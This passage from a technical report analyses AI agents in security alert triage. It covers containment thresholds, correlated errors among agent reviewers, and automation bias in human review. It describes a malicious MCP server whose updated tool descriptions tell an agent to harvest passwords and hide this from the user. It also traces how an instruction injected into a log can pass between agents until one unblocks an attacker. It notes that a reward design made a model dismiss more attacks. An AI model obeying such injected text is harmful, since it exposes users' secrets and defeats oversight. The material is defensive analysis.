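The altered version contained no malicious code, but it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without asking. Cline considers this harmless, but OpenClaw can run shell commands. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) found that the sandbox limiting OpenClaw's access to the rest of the computer is off by default.

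Cline concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads outsiders' text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access. The same reasoning applies to a security agent, which reads attackers' text every day. If the agent can isolate any computer, anyone who can write to a log it reads may be able to do the same.

A supplier's access creates a similar risk. In April 2026, attackers got into an employee's account at Vercel, a web hosting company. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Vercel traced the breach to a small AI tool that connected to its users' Google accounts. Attackers had compromised that connection, potentially affecting hundreds of users at many organisations.

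### Tools that change after approval

An agent's behaviour also depends on tools that other people maintain. Under MCP, a server sends the agent a description of each tool it offers. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so a server can put instructions to the model in them. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi et al., 2025) notes that MCP lets agents request human approval for sensitive operations. But *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that a server can influence the model before the agent has used any of that server's tools. A person who approves each call may then see only an ordinary call to some other tool.

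*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offered two harmless tools, for formatting and summarising text. After an agent had made three calls, the server sent new tool descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. A short security test would probably end before the change. In August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 changes to other people's projects within 74 minutes. Most of the changes would have connected the projects to this server. No project had merged any of them when Fogel checked, so the case shows that attackers try this method but doesn't show that it often succeeds.

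Fogel recommends recording a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and asking for approval again if the definition changes. That would have caught this server, but it would miss a tool whose code changes while its definition stays the same.

A fake package called postmark-mcp let agents send email. Postmark, the email company whose name it copied, says the package built trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16, in 2025, began secretly copying emails to an outside server. Emails would leak even if the agent chose the right tool and wrote the right message. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives a researcher's estimate of about 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Both figures rest on a guess about how many people who downloaded the package were using it.

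Attackers can also get in through established security tools. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP altered Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and published the altered version through Trivy's official channels. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that the release information for some of the altered components showed no change. On 24 March, the group also published two versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that stole credentials for a little over five hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*, advised anyone who had run an affected version to treat every secret it could access as exposed.

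A security agent might well use Trivy to scan a suspicious program and LiteLLM to reach its model. If the key for isolating computers is stored in the same environment, the attacker can steal it and use it directly. Neither the model's judgement nor an approval step inside the agent would then stop the attacker.

### Containment at a confidence threshold

An agent with trustworthy tools still needs a rule for when a verdict becomes an action. One simple rule is to act whenever the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. Canale tested this in a simulation of 73 attacks, of which the detectors had found 39, and compared three policies:

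- Under human review, a person checks every alert, after a delay that depends on working hours.
- Under automatic containment, a "malicious" verdict with at least 80% confidence isolates the affected computer, account or service at once. A "benign" verdict closes the alert, and a person checks the rest.
- The strict version of automatic containment raises the threshold to 95%.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Wrongful actions a day |
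|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | – |
| Automatic, 80% | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic, 95% | – | – | – | 14 | 1.3 |

(A dash means Canale gives no figure.) Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster but stopped only about half as many attacks. The real gain in speed may be smaller, because the two medians cover different sets of attacks and the 17 stopped automatically may have been easier to recognise.

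The system's wrongful actions affected harmless activity that resembled an attack. In one example, it isolated an engineer who was responding to an incident, which could prolong the incident.

Automatic containment seems to have stopped fewer attacks than human review because alerts had been closed, not because isolation was automatic. Canale does not name the model behind these verdicts, but the 16 actions and 6 reviews a day add up to the number of alerts that Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, left open in a test on the same attacks. In that test, flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, leaving 22 visible. If the simulation used the same verdicts, automatic containment stopped 17 of those 22 attacks (77%), while human review stopped 32 of all 39 (82%).

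A system could therefore isolate a computer when the verdict is "malicious" and send every other alert to a person. This might keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks, but people would have to review about 60 alerts a day instead of 6. Canale did not test this combination.

Raising the threshold made little difference. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, the daily rates work out to a drop from 24 actions to 21, and from three wrongful actions to two. These numbers are too small to show that the higher threshold is safer.

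A threshold also works only if the stated confidence reflects the real chance of being right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Small models that Canale had trained for triage stated 90% confidence on every alert, so every "malicious" verdict would trigger an action at an 80% threshold and none would at 95%.

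The simulated company had 200 people and about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would face. At the 80% threshold, 14 of the system's 16 daily actions were correct. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would still take two wrong actions a day but only one correct action a week, so about 93% of its actions would be wrong.

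The simulation may also overstate how well human review works. At 30 minutes per alert, Google's figure for a typical manual analysis, 76 reviews a day would take 38 hours of work, and a small team would fall behind. Canale gives no error rate for the simulated reviewers, though real reviewers can overlook mistakes.

### What a wrong action costs

A single threshold treats all actions alike, although a mistaken block on one address does far less damage than a mistaken shutdown of a central server. An organisation can instead set a threshold for each action from its expected cost. The cost C of acting wrongly is:

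C = d × t + f

Here d is the damage per hour, t is the number of hours until someone notices the mistake and reverses it, and f is the damage that remains afterwards. If p is the probability that the alert is a real attack, the expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p) × C. Waiting for a person has a cost too. If a real attacker would do harm h in the meantime, the expected cost of waiting is p × h. Acting at once is better when:

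p × h > (1 − p) × C

This means that p must exceed C / (C + h).

A domain controller is a server that checks logins for an organisation's Windows computers, so disabling it can lock out the whole staff. The figures below are invented.

| | Block one outside address | Disable a domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per hour (d) | $20 | $50,000 |
| Hours until reversal (t) | 2 | 4 |
| Lasting damage (f) | $0 | $20,000 |
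| Cost of a wrong action (C) | $40 | $220,000 |
| Expected cost if the chance of error is 10% | $4 | $22,000 |
| Harm from waiting for a person (h) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Probability of attack needed to act at once | 0.2% | 91.7% |

At a 90% probability of attack, the agent should block the address immediately but ask a person before it disables the domain controller. This depends heavily on what the attacker is about to do. If waiting would let the attacker encrypt the whole network, at a cost of $2 million, the required probability for disabling the domain controller would fall to about 10%. (The formula ignores the disruption from disabling the server in a real attack, on the assumption that the analyst would do the same thing half an hour later.)

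An action's blast radius is the range of people and systems it affects, which can be larger than it first appears. Blocking a single IP address, for example, might cut off a partner company's entire office or a cloud service that hosts thousands of websites.

The time it takes to reverse an action includes the time it takes someone to notice it. Staff notice within minutes that they can't log in, but a wrongly changed detection rule may go unnoticed for months because its only effect is that some alerts never appear. Some actions also make themselves harder to reverse. For example, disabling a domain controller could lock out the analysts who need to switch it back on.

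Developers can unintentionally set the threshold at which a model dismisses alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of +1 for dismissing a harmless alert and −1 for dismissing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0 if it was harmless and +0.5 if it was an attack. With these rewards, dismissing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%, a threshold far too high for most security teams. Before this training, the model dismissed 36% of attack alerts of kinds it had not seen. Afterward, it dismissed between 43% and 86% in all six runs, two of which used a larger penalty for dismissing an attack. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause of the increase but could not confirm it.

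### Least privilege, approval and rollback

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Unlike better prompts or a better model, it limits the damage from a wrong verdict. The investigating agent could have read-only access to logs, while a separate program carries out responses from a short list. That program could block an outside address for an hour or isolate an ordinary laptop, but reject any request that names a domain controller. Ge recommends giving each agent short-lived credentials that cover only its current subtask.

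An agent can have access to more than its listed permissions show, as happened at Cline. Cline has since removed its AI triage agent and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell access. It has also stopped using shared caches in processes that handle publishing credentials. Listed permissions may be even less reliable for tools from outside suppliers. Ge found that OpenClaw plugins declare their own permissions and that nothing checks whether they keep to them.

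An approval gate holds back an action until a person or program has checked it. Human approval removes much of the speed advantage and helps only if the approver notices the mistake. An automated gate is much faster. Ge had a second model check whether each proposed tool call was consistent with the original task. In a test of 100 cases, the whole system stopped 96% of malicious calls, with a median delay of about one second. Malicious plugins were harder to catch, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the gate.

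The automated gate would also block many legitimate calls. According to Ge, if 1% of calls were malicious, only 22.7% of the calls that the best local model blocked would be malicious. When the gate wrongly blocks a containment action, a real attacker has more time.

Such a gate cannot correct a mistaken verdict, because it checks only whether the call fits the task. Isolating the accounting server fits the task of responding to the alert, so the gate would probably allow it. A list of servers that no agent may isolate would prevent the isolation if the list included the accounting server.

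Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state after a mistake. The simplest form is an action that expires, such as a block that ends after an hour unless an analyst renews it. The expiry caps t in the cost formula, though an attacker could wait for the block to end.

Some damage can't be undone. The researcher quoted by Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that postmark-mcp stayed on the computers where it was installed even after it was removed from the registry, and that nobody could recall the copied emails.

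A rollback can also look complete when it isn't. Cline's management page showed no active tokens while the exposed token still worked. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the Trivy attacks to a single stolen credential that nobody had revoked. Cline now tests each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. After a reversal, a response tool should similarly check that the server is reachable.

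All of these limits slow or narrow a response, and some attacks leave little time. The altered Cline program appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline did not publish a corrected version until 11:23 a.m. An automatic response could have saved most of those eight hours, but it would not have needed a language model. Cline's releases now carry a cryptographic record of the code and build process that produced them, so an ordinary program could raise an alarm about any release that lacks this record.

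When a decision does require a model's judgement, automatic action is easiest to justify if it affects few people and is easy to undo. Canale similarly would allow it only in a narrow set of high-confidence cases with a small blast radius, within limits that a fixed policy sets in advance. Under such a policy, an agent could isolate a laptop for an hour at three in the morning, but would wake the on-call analyst to decide whether to isolate the domain controller.

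## How errors spread between agents

Many safeguards for AI security systems add another agent to review a verdict, check information from a tool or approve an action. Even if every agent passes its own tests, the system can still fail, because one agent may give another wrong input, and agents that look independent may make the same mistake.

### Five stages in a row

Suppose a team handles each alert in five stages. One agent chooses the type of investigation, and others write the log searches, summarise the results, reach a verdict and draft the response. Each agent is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all five are right is:

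0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

Almost one alert in four would then contain at least one error.

Both assumptions affect the result. If a check after each stage fixed half of that stage's errors, all five stages would be right 88% of the time (0.975^5). If all five agents failed on the same difficult alerts, the figure would be 95%, because their errors would overlap. When errors overlap, assuming independence underestimates the accuracy of a chain but overestimates how many errors agents catch by checking one another's verdicts.

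The 95% may be too high, because tests usually give an agent correct input. In the accounting-server case, the agent that writes the searches might use the wrong time zone. The next agent would accurately summarise the wrong hour, and a third would reach a verdict that is reasonable given that summary but wrong.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example from manufacturing. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory's schedule and book trucks for far more goods than are needed. A person might have questioned the number, but Reid and colleagues argue that language-model agents typically accept another agent's output as a valid starting point.

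*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting experiment. The later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that wrong runs often finish without an error signal, which makes such failures easy to overlook.

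### Three reviewers who miss the same attacks

Suppose three agents review every alert, and the team dismisses an alert only if all three agree it is harmless. Each agent misses 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of attacks (0.2^3) get past all three.

Engineers who design backup systems rarely assume that components fail independently, because one flood can stop every pump in a building. To estimate these common-cause failures, they often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause affects the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI agents that check other agents.

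Suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause:

1. Each reviewer's miss rate is p = 0.20, and the beta factor is β = 0.30. A shared cause therefore makes all three miss an attack with probability c = β × p = 0.06.
2. On the other 94% of attacks, each reviewer misses independently with probability q. The total must still be 20%, so c + (1 − c) × q = 0.20, which gives q = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 0.149.
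3. The probability that all three miss is c + (1 − c) × q^3 = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0033 ≈ 0.063.

The team misses 6.3% of attacks, almost eight times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors. Adding reviewers barely helps, because the rate cannot fall below 6%. Removing shared causes works better, because with a beta factor of 10%, two reviewers would both miss 5.3% of attacks, which is below the 6% minimum at 30%.

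The effect also depends on how the team combines the verdicts:

| Rule for dismissing an alert | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers must agree | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| A majority is enough | 10.4% | 11.6% |

Shared causes of error matter less when three reviewers decide by majority vote, but only because two of them often miss the same attack independently. Dismissing an alert only when all three agree it is harmless catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If each reviewer independently escalated 6% of harmless alerts, the team would escalate 17% of them.

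The 30% is an assumption, and to measure it a team would need attacks that each reviewer had judged separately. The model also treats reviewers with nothing in common as fully independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this is too optimistic, because some cases are hard for everyone. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

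### Different models, similar mistakes

The most obvious shared cause is the base model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated between agents running on the same model, and found an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ between n agents into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

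At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

The number of effective votes can still understate the danger. The three reviewers in the earlier example have a correlation of about 0.26, which makes them worth 2.0 effective votes. Two independent reviewers would both miss 4% of attacks, but all three of these reviewers miss the same 6.3%.

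Models from different companies also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

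Better models may not stop errors from spreading between agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

That 60% does not apply directly to alert triage. An attack alert has only one wrong verdict, dismissal, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. The more relevant figure is how often both are wrong, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured something closer to this. In its tests, two agents did the same task without seeing each other's work. Even when the agents used models from different vendors, the odds of one failing were about 18.5 times as high if the other had failed. If two reviewers each missed 20% of attacks and their misses were as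 closely linked, about 13% of attacks would get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. The tasks were not alert triage, so the real figure could be much lower.

Mixing models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the wording of the prompts.

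A majority vote can also do worse than its best member when the other members are much weaker. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models read official hazard codes from pages about chemicals. On substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected against relying on the worst model, but the test covered only nine substances, too few to show whether the vote was less reliable than GPT-5-mini.

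Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the voting step itself failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. A short program that counts votes should rarely fail, but many agent teams instead use a language model to weigh the reviewers' arguments, and that model can make mistakes.

### Shared evidence and early agreement

Different models can fail together if they read the same false document. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers deciding by majority vote on unsafe tasks. Without a shared fault, the majority was wrong in 0.7% of cases. When a shared retrieval fault misled the reviewers, individual reviewers were wrong about 87% of the time and the majority was wrong 97% of the time. A majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely, so it increases errors when each reviewer is more likely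 to be wrong than right. The simulation assumes how strongly a fault affects each reviewer and does not show how often such faults occur.

In the accounting-server case, three different models might all retrieve the forged note about the nightly backup and dismiss the alert. A better design would give each model different evidence. One could read the note, another could check the backup program's records, and a third could trace which program started the command.

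Errors can also spread when agents share the same context. A reviewer that receives only the investigator's summary can't notice a record that the summary left out. In Tsegai and colleagues' example of the web-server scan, two more agents approved the dismissal based on the same thin evidence.

Agents can also influence one another. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in which open models discussed questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. The table shows how the majority's answer changed from the start to the end of a discussion.

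| Majority at the start | Majority at the end | Share of discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Right | Right | 35.0% |

Discussion corrected many more answers than it made wrong, but about two-thirds of wrong majorities stayed wrong. In 13.5% of cases, a minority of agents began with the right answer but failed to change the outcome, while in 5.8% they succeeded. On ethical questions, however, discussion made 12.3% of answers wrong and corrected only 3.3%.

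Early agreement seems to be one reason discussions fail. Agents agreed too soon in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones, although this doesn't prove that early agreement caused the failures. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Agents also became more confident during a discussion even when they were wrong, so a team's growing confidence is a poor reason to isolate a server automatically.

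A triage system can avoid some of this by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the others' verdicts. It can then escalate any alert the reviewers disagree on, so that a majority can't overrule the one agent that noticed an attack. Neither step helps when all the reviewers make the same error independently.

### MAST and the Gradient Institute's account

Research on how agent teams fail often starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 1,642 traces (records of agents' work) from seven agent frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains how its 14 failure modes fall into three groups:

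- System design issues include agents that ignore their task or role, and teams with no clear condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment includes agents that restart a conversation, drift away from the task or ignore a colleague's input.
- Task verification failures include missing, incomplete and incorrect checks of a result.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is poorly structured. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion and proposes redundancy and consensus, but the beta-factor calculation shows how much these depend on errors being independent. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so the original traces are weak evidence of how common each failure is today.

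Some of the failures are also fairly harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was much more closely associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some of that gap exists by definition, because approving a wrong answer counts as incorrect verification. The labels are also uncertain, since language models that judged the same failed runs in *MAESTRO* often disagreed about the cause.

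Reid and colleagues took a risk management approach in their report for the Gradient Institute, which the Australian government supported. The report is for organisations that control all the agents they use, and it identifies six ways in which individually safe agents can form an unsafe team. The last column of the table applies these to alert triage.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example in alert triage |
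|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on a colleague's error | A wrong time zone leads to an empty search and then a dismissal |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret a message differently | One agent reports a laptop as "contained", and another closes the whole incident |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models share a weakness | Every reviewer misreads the same disguised command |
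| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a claim without checking it | Reviewers repeat the first "benign" verdict with growing confidence |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | Two agents each assume that the other has searched the email logs |
| Mixed motives | Agents meet their own targets at the team's expense | An agent with a target for closing alerts passes on too few |

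Communication failures can happen even when every message is true. In another of the report's invented examples, an agent managing a power grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes another blackout. A message with separate fields for the substation's condition and the load it can carry would have prevented the confusion.

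The report describes how failures happen and ways to analyse them, but does not estimate how often each one occurs. It also focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

### Does the team's structure matter?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. Each team and each single agent had the same total token budget.

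Agents in independent teams worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Agents in decentralised teams discussed their answers and sought consensus. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct discussion between agents.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failed tasks, relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" |
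|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. It doesn't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed on only about 18% more tasks than single agents. (The third column follows from the completion rates. Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range, about 1.1 to 1.3.) Error amplification did not significantly predict team performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors.

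The results still suggest that comparing answers is worthwhile, since the only structure that clearly did worse on average was the one in which agents never compared them. The results don't show that majority voting fails, because the independent teams did not vote.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the type of task. On financial analysis, centralised teams completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On game planning, where each step depended on the one before, teams completed 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

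### Injected messages and misplaced trust

An instruction that an attacker hides in a log can pass through a team in much the same way as an ordinary mistake:

1. An agent reads the log and repeats the instruction in its summary, or presents the attacker's claim as a fact.
2. The investigating agent receives the summary as a message from a colleague. The summary no longer shows that an outsider wrote part of it.
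3. The investigating agent accepts the claim and asks the response agent to unblock the attacker's address.
4. The response agent confirms that the request came from the investigating agent, which may make such requests, and carries it out.

The response agent has become a confused deputy for someone whose text it never read. Checking the sender's identity does not help, because the message did come from the investigating agent. The text also seems more trustworthy after each step. Developers may have labelled the original log as untrusted data, but that label is lost if the summary does not include it.

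A reviewing agent may not stop the message either. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an injection that takes over one agent tends to fool a reviewer from the same model family too. Suppose an injection fools the agent and the reviewer 3% of the time each. It would fool both in 0.09% of attempts if their errors were independent, but in 3% if they always fell for the same text, in which case the reviewer would add no protection.

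The effects of an injection can look like an ordinary coordination failure. *LumiMAS* (2025) uses MAST to classify these effects, which can include an agent abandoning its task or withholding information from other agents. It links some of the same symptoms to invented facts, so an operator who sees an agent drift from its task can't tell from that alone whether someone attacked it.

Consensus designs are meant to limit the damage by not relying on any single agent. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built one that decides whether drones and other devices may access resources on a simulated military network. An orchestrating agent consults specialist agents, such as those for identity, certificates and threats. Any of these three can block a request. The system grants a request only if all the consulted agents agree and a combined score, which includes other agents' assessments,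 reaches a threshold.

Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent could deny access but never grant it alone. This holds only if the attack affects only one specialist agent. All the agents ran on the same Llama 3.1 model and read details of the request in their prompts, so one instruction hidden in a request might influence several of them. The orchestrator is also a language-model agent, and it can issue access tokens. The researchers did not test prompt injection.

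Their comparison with an ordinary program is more informative. On 160 artificial requests, the agents made the right decision 95% of the time. A program that applied the same policies as fixed rules made no errors and answered in less than a millisecond, while the agents took 46 to 134 seconds in the timed examples. Written rules covered every request, which favored the program. Where such rules exist, a program is a better last check than another agent because it does not interpret the request's text as instructions.

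For decisions that rules can't cover, the system can attach the original source to each claim and keep it attached through every handoff. The response tool could then refuse to unblock an address if the only reason to do so came from text an outsider wrote.

### When specialised roles help

The strongest case for agent teams in alert triage comes from *CORTEX*, which compared a team with single agents on investigations from real security operations centres. The team's specialist agents follow separate procedures for seven kinds of activity, such as unusual logins, new user accounts and suspicious commands. For logins, one step is to check whether a user appeared in two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. The team escalates if any specialist finds a reason to.

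| | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for alerts that need action | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tool calls per alert | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens per alert | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

The higher F1 is good evidence that the whole system worked better, but not that dividing the work between agents caused the improvement. CORTEX used more than five times as many tokens as the single agent and made more than twice as many tool calls, although both had the same limit on tool use. Its specialist agents also had detailed criteria for each kind of alert. A single agent with the same criteria and a similar number of tokens might have closed much of the gap.

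The effect on missed attacks is less clear. The paper's main results don't report recall separately, and its definition of the false-positive rate is ambiguous. Read literally, the definition covers alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action, which would be misses, not false alarms.

Other experiments suggest that giving agents better evidence helps more than assigning them roles. Pitre and colleagues found that explicit roles had no detectable effect, but retrieval cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several facts. In AIDA, the separate challenger and judge reduced false alarms but did not catch more attacks.

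Specialised roles are most promising when agents can investigate separate questions about an alert. For a suspicious login, one agent could check the user's travel, another the laptop's recent activity and a third the changes to the account. These checks use different records, so one missing log does not necessarily mislead all three agents. Kim and colleagues' results on financial analysis fit this pattern because those teams could divide the research and combine it afterwards.

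A single agent is often the better choice when each search depends on the last. In the accounting-server case, an investigator might find the program that started the command, then the account that installed it, and then the computer that account logged in from. Passing the case to a new agent after each discovery would add three handoffs and might lose the detail the next search needs.

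## How much human review catches

Agents that check one another often share a model, so they make the same mistakes. Most designs therefore rely on a person, who doesn't share that model, as the last check. However, that person usually sees the agent's verdict before judging the evidence. Automation bias can then lead them to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the agent did not flag. Liu and Gao looked for both kinds of error in models that read tool reports.

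### A trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts work with the email version of Microsoft's triage agent. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 analysts came from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and their pay depended on speed and accuracy. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

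- The control group (52 analysts) worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. Emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) received the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know about the agent.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue. Bono labeled one attack "not malicious", with an explanation borrowed from a similar harmless email, and labeled one harmless email "malicious". This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

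| Email | Agent's verdict | Analyst's judgement | Aware group | Control group (saw no verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The aware group did not simply accept "malicious" verdicts, since the small differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. But when the verdict was wrongly "not malicious", about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw it (46%) missed the attack, compared with about 9 of 52 (17%) in the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email.

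The control group caught more attacks partly because it was more suspicious of everything, and it called 35% of harmless emails malicious. A standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart is:

d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. On the emails with "not malicious" verdicts, d′ was about 1.2 for the aware group and 1.3 for the control group. So the verdicts mostly made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, and hardly changed how well they told attacks from harmless emails. Some of that shift was reasonable, because 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts in each queue were correct.

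The order of the emails may also have contributed. The aware group always saw the planted miss after the first five emails, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group's miss rate could have separated this effect from the verdict's, but Bono does not report it.

### The gains and what they assume

The agent normally closes emails it judges harmless, so Bono estimated the gains by combining the aware group's answers on the emails the agent flagged as malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the rest.

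| | Control group | With an agent that makes no errors | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Attacks found per analyst minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The largest gains, a 77% higher F1 and 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute, occurred only with an agent that made no errors. Most of the gain in speed came from skipping emails, and only about 17% came from seeing the verdicts and explanations. Microsoft's product announcement says the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" but omits that this is a rate per minute. Even with a perfect agent, the share of attacks caught rose only from 79% to 88%.

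Recall with the 80% agent was 70%, four percentage points below the control group after Bono adjusted for experience. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and Bono concludes that the gains did not reduce protection. But the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 8, so the trial was too small to show whether recall stays within three points of manual review, which Bono gives as an example of an acceptable range.

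### What gets past both checks

If the agent misses 20% of attacks, the trial's figures give:

| Review of "not malicious" verdicts | Calculation | Attacks that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst who does not see the verdict | 0.20 × 0.17 | 3.4% |
| An analyst who sees the verdict | 0.20 × 0.46 | 9.2% |
| No review | 0.20 × 1 | 20% |

The sample is small, so the 9.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 12%.

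Analysts also miss attacks by overruling correct "malicious" verdicts. The aware group did this 12% of the time, which adds 9.6% of all attacks (0.80 × 0.12) to those missed. The total miss rate is 18.8% if analysts review everything and 29.6% if they review only "malicious" verdicts. The control group missed between 18% and 21%, depending on which of Bono's results one uses. An agent with full human review therefore caught about as many attacks as analysts working alone.

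The agent's real misses may be harder to catch than the planted ones, which were attacks the agent had recognised. An email that fools the agent may also be more convincing to a person. If analysts who did not see the agent's verdict missed 40% of such emails, 8% of attacks would still pass both checks.

### Closing emails without review

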